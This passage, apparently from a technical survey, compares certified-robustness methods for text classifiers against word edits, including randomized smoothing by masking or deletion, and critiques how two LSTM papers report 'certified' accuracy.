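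This design uses interval bounds in only a few layers, where they stay fairly tight. On IMDB reviews, Zhao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 76.5% against listed replacements. Interval bounds alone gave 74.2% for Jia and colleagues' convolutional network and 84.78% for one with specially trained word vectors. The replacement lists and test texts may differ, but these figures suggest that voting is useful because it can handle large networks, not because it raises certified accuracy.

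Text-CRS uses different noise for each kind of edit. It pads every text to a fixed length and represents an edit as a movement of words combined with a change to their vectors. Inserting a word moves all later words one place and adds a new vector, so Text-CRS handles the movement with random reordering and the new vector with Gaussian noise. For deletions, it sets random word vectors to zero. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on news items, product reviews and film reviews, with LSTMs and BERT as base classifiers.

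The Melbourne group object that these distances do not translate into a number of arbitrary edits. Deleting the first word of a text that fills all $n$ positions moves $n-1$ words by one place each and the resulting gap by $n-1$ places, a total of $2(n-1)$. Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most $n$, even with a unanimous vote. For a text of 100 words, the total is 198 and the limit is 100. A deletion near the end moves fewer words, so the certificate may still cover it.

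For insertions, the certified distance for word vectors is also smaller than the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary. The certificate therefore covers some inserted words and not others, as with a ball around "city".

### Deleting random words

CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability $p$ and classifies the remaining text. Deletion leaves no placeholder, so copies of two texts can match even if the texts differ in length. If an adversary inserts "very" into a question, every copy that drops "very" could also have come from the original.

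For $r$ replaced words, copies match when all the replaced words are gone, which has probability $p^r$. The winner's share can then fall by at most $1 - p^r$, and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount. With a lower bound $\mu_A$ on the winner's share and an upper bound $\mu_B$ on the runner-up's, the certificate holds if

$$ \mu_A - \mu_B > 2(1 - p^r). $$

In this calculation, insertions and deletions weaken the guarantee less than replacements do, so the same condition covers any mixture of $r$ edits. The condition contains no estimated factor like $\beta$. With $p = 0.9$, $\mu_A = 0.95$ and $\mu_B = 0.05$, it holds for up to five edits.

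Even a unanimous vote can certify at most three edits at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. The next table compares CERT-ED with the Melbourne group's own run of RanMASK, both at a rate of 90%. RanMASK's medians cover only replacements, while CERT-ED's also cover insertions and deletions.

| Texts | Average words | RanMASK: clean | RanMASK: median | CERT-ED: clean | CERT-ED: median |
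|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.4% | 4 | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Emails, spam or not | 228 | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| News, reliable or not | 270 | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| News, satirical or not | 385 | 92.1% | 4 | 93.2% | 5 |

For the emails, the median of six equals the ceiling. Raising the deletion rate to 99% increased it to 25 edits, but clean accuracy fell to 84.2%. IMDB has a median of only two although its reviews are long, which again suggests that sentiment depends on few words.

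The Melbourne group also count how many texts each certificate covers, using a vocabulary of 50,265 entries. For satirical news at a rate of 95%, the median is about $10^{55}$ texts for CERT-ED and $10^{47}$ for RanMASK. These counts are a poor measure of protection against plausible edits, since nearly all of the texts contain random words that no adversary would choose. Most of the difference between the medians comes from a single additional edit, eight instead of seven.

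Short questions are hard to certify. At a deletion rate of 90%, a ten-word question loses all its words in 35% of the copies. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same class, whatever the question was. For a question of any other class, the winner's share of the votes is at most 0.65 and the runner-up's is at least 0.35, so the certificate can cover at most one edit, or two at a deletion rate of 80%.

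### Language models as base classifiers

Voting uses only the predicted classes, so the base classifier can be a large language model that a company offers through a paid interface. Models not trained on texts with gaps may handle them badly. SelfDenoise (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore hides words as RanMASK does, then uses a language model to fill the gaps before classification.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to certify larger radii with less computation. They use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as the base classifier. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. A program then replaces random words with synonyms from WordNet or words with similar vectors. Finally, it groups the altered copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group.

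Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 copies of each of 2,000 texts per dataset. The table gives the average number of replaced words they report as certified. GSM8K contains school math word problems.

| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

They also estimate that CluCERT is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because looking up synonyms is quicker than filling gaps with a language model.

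However, the proof does not support CluCERT's radii, because it assumes that two copies are identical whenever all the replaced words are hidden. That is true if the words filling the gaps depend only on the visible text, but CluCERT chooses synonyms of the hidden word. If the adversary replaces "city" with "country", CluCERT may fill the gap with "nation" instead of "town", so hiding the word does not remove the adversary's influence.

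Three other steps weaken the guarantee. Like Zeng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a factor that they estimate from the vote share. The radius applies to the shortened text, but an adversary edits the full text and may change which words remain after shortening. Grouping the copies also discards votes, so the remaining votes are no longer the independent sample that the Clopper-Pearson bound requires.

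A larger radius on GSM8K is not clearly an improvement, because CluCERT's certificate covers all replacements of up to $d$ words, including numbers. Changing a number usually changes the correct answer, just as replacing "city" with "country" does.

### The cost of a certificate by vote

RanMASK runs the base classifier 6,000 times per text, 1,000 times to predict the class and 5,000 times to certify it. On an Nvidia A100 processor, 5,000 runs took the Melbourne group an average of 4.0 seconds per AG News text with RanMASK and 2.4 seconds with CERT-ED. For satirical news, the times were 17.8 and 5.8 seconds. CERT-ED is faster because it deletes words, which shortens the copies. When the base classifier is a commercial language model, each run is also a paid query.

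The certificate holds only with a stated probability. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the lower bound may be too high for up to 5% of texts on average, or 50 in a test set of 1,000. Many of these errors are harmless because the true share is still large enough. A stricter level lowers the bound only slightly. With 3,500 votes out of 5,000, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers the bound from 0.689 to 0.680.

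The certificate covers only the voting classifier, so someone who certifies a text by vote and then runs RoBERTa once on each incoming text has no guarantee. Every prediction needs its own vote, and a vote over a finite number of copies can differ from the result over unlimited copies. If the certified class has a true share of 0.51 on an altered text, it gets fewer than half the votes about 38% of the time with 100 copies and 25% with 1,000. Zhao and colleagues' prediction procedure therefore gives no answer when the vote is too close.

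Voting also complicates the comparison with attacks. Many attacks look for words whose replacement slightly lowers the classifier's confidence, but a vote count often stays the same after a small change. Zeng and colleagues tested a version of RanMASK that hides only 5% of the words, too few to certify anything. On AG News, it kept 68.6% accuracy under TextFooler when it counted votes, but only 13.2% when it averaged the base classifier's raw scores.

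Slow classifiers can look robust for a similar reason. The Melbourne group stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On satirical news, every run of the CLARE attack against the two voting classifiers reached this limit, so their accuracy under attack equaled their clean accuracy.

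## Checking a published claim of certified robustness

Authors sometimes call a result "certified" when no proof supports the reported figure. Five checks, in this order, show whether one does:

1. Which perturbation set does the claim cover, and do the experiments use the same set?
2. Do the bounds run through the whole network, from the word vectors to the class scores?
3. Does the figure count proofs or failed attacks?
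4. Which texts are in the denominator?
5. Does the proof allow for rounding error and, if it relies on random copies, for sampling error?

The order saves work, because the fifth check is pointless if the second or third shows that there is no certificate.

Two recent methods for LSTMs make good test cases. Bouri and Saoud introduced growth bound matrices (GBM) in 2025, and Bouri and colleagues extended them in 2026 to smooth growth bound tensors (S-GBT). Both papers derive valid inequalities and report high "certified robust accuracy".

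### Limits on slope and curvature

A growth bound matrix limits how steeply each output of a function can change with each input. If the function has inputs $x_j$ and outputs $F_i$, the entries must satisfy

$$ \left| \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} \right| \le \mathcal{M}_{ij} $$

everywhere in the region of possible inputs. If input $j$ moves by $\delta_j$ and the region contains the straight line between the old and new inputs, the mean value theorem gives

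$$ |F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j|. $$

The toy classifier for "Which city lies on the Danube?" has slopes of 1 and −1, so both entries of its matrix are 1. Replacing "city" with "town" or "village" moves the first coordinate by at most 0.3 and the second by at most 0.6, so the score can fall by at most 0.9, from 0.85 to −0.05. The box gives the same lower bound, and because it is negative, the result is inconclusive.

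Bouri and Saoud also incorrectly state that the largest entry of the matrix is a Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm. For the function $x_1 + x_2$, both entries of the matrix are 1, but moving both inputs by 0.1 changes the function by 0.2. The correct constant is the largest row sum, which for a 300-dimensional word vector can be 300 times as large. The mistake doesn't affect the inequality above, but a certificate based on the largest entry could be false.

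S-GBT adds a limit $\mathcal{T}_{ijk}$ on each second derivative, which measures curvature:

$$ |F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac12 \sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|. $$

The first sum is already a valid bound, and adding the second can only increase it. For a given network, S-GBT's inequality therefore can't certify any text that GBM's doesn't, although Bouri and colleagues claim tighter certified robustness.

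Curvature would help if the first sum used the slope at the original input instead of the steepest slope in the region. For example, if $u$ starts at 1 and moves by up to 0.5 either way, the slope of $\tanh(u)$ is 0.420 at the start and at most 0.786 in the range, and the curvature is at most 0.770.

| Method | Lower bound on $\tanh(u)$ |
|---|---|
| Steepest slope (GBM) | 0.368 |
| Steepest slope and curvature (S-GBT) | 0.272 |
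| Actual slope and curvature | 0.455 |
| True minimum | 0.462 |

The third method needs a smooth function, so it would fail for the convolutional networks in these papers. These networks keep only the largest output of each filter, and the slope jumps when a different part of the text produces that output.

Both methods use their limits as a training penalty. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, the two objectives are

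$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{GBM:} \quad & (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L} + \beta \sum_{i,j} \mathcal{M}_{ij}\\
\text{S-GBT:} \quad & \mathcal{L} + \beta \sum_{i,j} \mathcal{M}_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalties. On film reviews, the GBM penalty lowered the sum of the matrix entries from 96.50 to 45.33 for a bidirectional LSTM and from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network. But a smaller sum does not certify a text, because calculating the penalties does not involve comparing the possible change with any text's margin.

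### The set in the definition and the words in the attack

Both papers define the perturbation set as all combinations of listed replacements, with up to eight neighbours per word within a distance of 0.5. Both report measuring this distance between GloVe vectors. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) uses the same limits but measures distance between counter-fitted vectors.

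The choice of vectors could make a large difference. Yang and colleagues report an average distance of 8.54 between the GloVe vectors in their models, so a limit of 0.5 would probably leave most words with no replacements. Bouri and Saoud cite Jia and colleagues for the setting and may well have meant counter-fitted vectors too. A certificate would have to specify which vectors were used, because certifying a text is trivial if none of its words have replacements.

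A second doubt is that the attacks may use replacements outside the defined set, because PWWS, the genetic attack and PSO each take them from a different source by default. If so, their results would not bound robust accuracy.

Judging by the published numbers, the attacks do not seem to have all used the same lists. On film reviews, accuracy under the three attacks differs by at most 3.3 points for every earlier defense in the tables. Against GBM and S-GBT, however, accuracy is 7 to 12 points higher under PSO than under the strongest attack. PSO may have used different words in these newer tests, although the penalties could also have made its search less effective.

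### One LSTM cell per direction

For an LSTM, both papers bound only a single step, computed at the last cell in each reading direction. If we ignore the question mark, the last forward cell in "Which city lies on the Danube?" reads "Danube" and the last backward cell reads "Which". Replacing "city" affects these cells only through the states they receive, and the papers do not bound how much the replacement changes those states.

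This omission can leave most of the change uncounted. Suppose each replaced word directly shifts the state by up to 0.1 and each step passes on 90% of the earlier shift. The last word alone can shift the final state by 0.1, but ten replaced words can shift it by 0.65. If each step instead enlarges the earlier shift by 10%, ten words can shift it by 1.59.

The shortcut makes sense as a training method because all cells in one direction share the same weights. It also helps explain GBM's speed. Bouri and Saoud report 25 seconds per pass through the film reviews, compared with almost five minutes for interval training, which bounds every step of texts up to 512 words.

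For convolutional networks, the bounds cover all the word vectors but exclude the output layer. In the ReLU networks that Bouri and Saoud used, dividing all filters and their biases by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 leaves every class score unchanged but reduces the sum of the matrix entries by 90%. Ordinary weight decay discourages such large output weights, but the sum alone is not enough to determine how robust the classifier is.

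The inequality is also loose for these networks when every word may change. It adds up the effects of all the words in a review, although each filter covers only three to five words at a time and the network keeps only one output per filter. For a review of 231 words whose vectors all move by similar amounts, its bound can be about 46 to 77 times larger than necessary.

Bouri and Saoud also used BERT to supply the word vectors for an LSTM. They computed the bounds starting from BERT's output, but replacing one word also changes BERT's vectors for the other words. A certificate against word replacement would have to bound those changes too.

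### Where the 90.7% comes from

Bouri and colleagues report "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, about 23.4 points more than GBM. In their results table, 90.7 appears once, for the convolutional network under the PSO attack, in a column labeled accuracy under attack. The bidirectional LSTM's accuracy under the same attack is 89.8%.

The PSO (particle swarm optimization) attack keeps a population of altered texts and moves them towards the most damaging ones found so far. The 90.7% is the share of tested texts on which this search failed, which does not prove that the classifier is robust on those texts.

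The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud report on film reviews is also accuracy under the PSO attack. They compare it with the 67.6% that an interval-trained LSTM scores under the same attack, a difference of 16.7 points. Neither paper counts the texts for which its inequality proves the prediction robust, so the certified accuracy of both methods is unknown.

PWWS is more informative than PSO here, because the same convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers scored lower under it, at 88.6%. The share of texts that survive all three attacks can't exceed that figure.

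Bouri and Saoud explain that, on a less sensitive network, attacks "face significant difficulty in identifying effective perturbations". This is a strength but also a reason for caution, because a defense can make counterexamples harder to find without removing them, as Huang and colleagues' results with HotFlip showed.

### Putting the misclassified texts back

In the S-GBT results table, the convolutional network classifies 63.3% of unaltered Yahoo! Answers texts correctly but 90.7% under attack. Since an attack cannot raise accuracy over a fixed set of texts, the two percentages must have different denominators. In describing the metric, Bouri and colleagues confirm that they attacked only texts that the network had first classified correctly.

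To include the other texts, multiply the two figures:

$$ \text{accuracy under attack over all texts} \approx \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{share that survives the attack}. $$

For the headline result, this is 0.633 × 0.907 = 0.574, or about 57%.

GBM's denominator is less certain. Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 randomly sampled test texts and don't mention removing misclassified ones, which suggests they counted all 1,000. The table compares the two methods under PSO and gives GBM's figure for both possible denominators.

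| Texts and network | S-GBT: published | S-GBT: all texts | GBM: if published figure counts all texts | GBM: if it counts only correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| Film reviews, bidirectional LSTM | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% | 75.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers, bidirectional LSTM | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% | 50.1% |

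If GBM's figures count all texts, GBM is ahead in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and attack, and S-GBT's lead of 23.4 points on Yahoo! Answers becomes a deficit of about 10. If GBM's figures also leave out misclassified texts, S-GBT leads on Yahoo! Answers by about 8 points for the convolutional network. GBM would still be ahead for that network on film reviews under all three attacks, because S-GBT's clean accuracy there is 79.4%, compared with GBM's 90.2%.

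The figures for standard training and the four earlier defenses match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal. Yang and colleagues also sampled 1,000 test texts at random, and a comparison with Jia and colleagues suggests that their accuracy figures cover all of these texts, including those misclassified before the attack. For an interval-trained convolutional network on film reviews, Yang and colleagues report 76.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews. If the 76.0% covered only correctly classified reviews, accuracy over all reviews would be 62.1%, far below even the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified for their own network.

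S-GBT's 57.4% on Yahoo! Answers is therefore best compared with these earlier results. It is higher than the 54.8% for interval training but lower than the 62.5% for ATFL, an adversarial training method.

Both later tables leave out an earlier result for FTML, a method developed by Yang and colleagues. FTML also trains the word vectors to bring listed synonyms closer together. The next table uses the published figures to compare FTML with GBM on film reviews.

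| Network | Method | PWWS | Genetic attack | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | FTML | 81.1% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| | GBM | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | FTML | 79.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| | GBM | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

FTML does better than GBM under two of the three attacks, so GBM's claim to consistently outperform existing defenses depends partly on which defenses the table includes.

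Recomputing the stated gains can also reveal inconsistencies. For the convolutional network on film reviews under PWWS, Bouri and colleagues list 80.3% for S-GBT, 76.3% for GBM and a gain of 5.7 points, but the difference is 4.0. On Yahoo! Answers, they state a gain of 15.8 points, but their figures differ by 22.4.

As of April 2026, the publication record for Bouri and Saoud's paper listed no correction. The S-GBT paper repeats GBM's results unchanged and does not mention the difference in denominators.

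### Rounding and sampling

A proof on paper assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds almost every result. Near 10, for example, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.000001 apart. If two class scores are near 10 and the computed lower bound on the margin is 0.000001, the true bound could be negative. A strict implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It is simpler to require a margin well above the possible rounding error, but this proves robustness only if someone has bounded that error.

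Neither paper discusses rounding. Their published figures contain no certificates, so the omission matters little there, but it would matter to anyone who used the inequalities to issue certificates. The networks give the same answer each time, so there is no need for confidence bounds like those for a smoothed classifier's votes.

The choice of test texts still adds uncertainty. With 1,000 texts, a result of 90.7% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points. The gaps on Yahoo! Answers are far larger than that, but some of the 12 comparisons are much closer. For the bidirectional LSTM on film reviews under PWWS, GBM's published 76.8% and S-GBT's recalculated 76.1% are practically tied.

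### From slope bounds to a certificate

A certificate for an LSTM would have to follow the possible change through every step. Start with the substitution sets. For each position $k$, let $d_k$ contain the largest change that any listed word makes to each coordinate, such as (0.3, 0.6) for "city". Let $\Delta a_k$ and $\Delta c_k$ be bounds on how far the hidden and cell states can move. Both are zero before the first word, and then

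$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta a_k &= \mathcal{M}_x\, d_k + \mathcal{M}_a\, \Delta a_{k-1} + \mathcal{M}_c\, \Delta c_{k-1}\\
\Delta c_k &= \mathcal{N}_x\, d_k + \mathcal{N}_a\, \Delta a_{k-1} + \mathcal{N}_c\, \Delta c_{k-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $\mathcal{M}$ bound the slopes of the hidden state, and the matrices $\mathcal{N}$ bound the slopes of the cell state. Bouri and Saoud already derive both, because they need the cell state's slopes to bound the hidden state's slopes.

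After the last word, the output layer turns the change in the hidden state into a change in the margin. The prediction $y$ is certified if, for every rival class $j$,

$$ F_y(x) - F_j(x) > |W^F_y - W^F_j| \cdot \Delta a_m, $$

where the vertical bars mean the absolute value of each weight. For a bidirectional LSTM, the right-hand side also needs the corresponding term from the backward direction.

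The slope limits must hold for every state that the allowed texts can produce, so using a single wide range for all texts would make them very loose. The cell state can grow by almost 1 per word, so it could in principle approach 512 after 512 words. Its slope with respect to the forget gate's pre-activation could then be almost 128. Interval propagation could give narrower ranges for each text, but GBM would lose some of its speed. The share of texts that this calculation would certify is unknown, and should be compared with Jia and colleagues' 63.0%.

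### What the attack results are worth

The results are still impressive as evidence of resistance to known attacks. On film reviews, the bidirectional LSTM with standard training kept 0.2% accuracy under PWWS, while the one with the GBM penalty kept 76.8%. If that figure leaves out texts misclassified before the attack, it still corresponds to 68.8% of all texts. The GBM model's clean accuracy was 89.6%, slightly higher than with standard training and 12 points higher than with interval training. Someone who needs an accurate classifier that withstands common attacks, but doesn't need a guarantee, may reasonably prefer GBM to interval training.

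The benefit is smaller for S4, a newer kind of recurrent network whose state changes linearly from step to step. The GBM penalty reduced the sum of S4's matrix entries by 43%, but S4's accuracy was only 49.4% under the PWWS attack and 42.6% under the PSO attack.

A complete check on short questions with a few replacements per word would be a stronger test of both penalties than more attacks.
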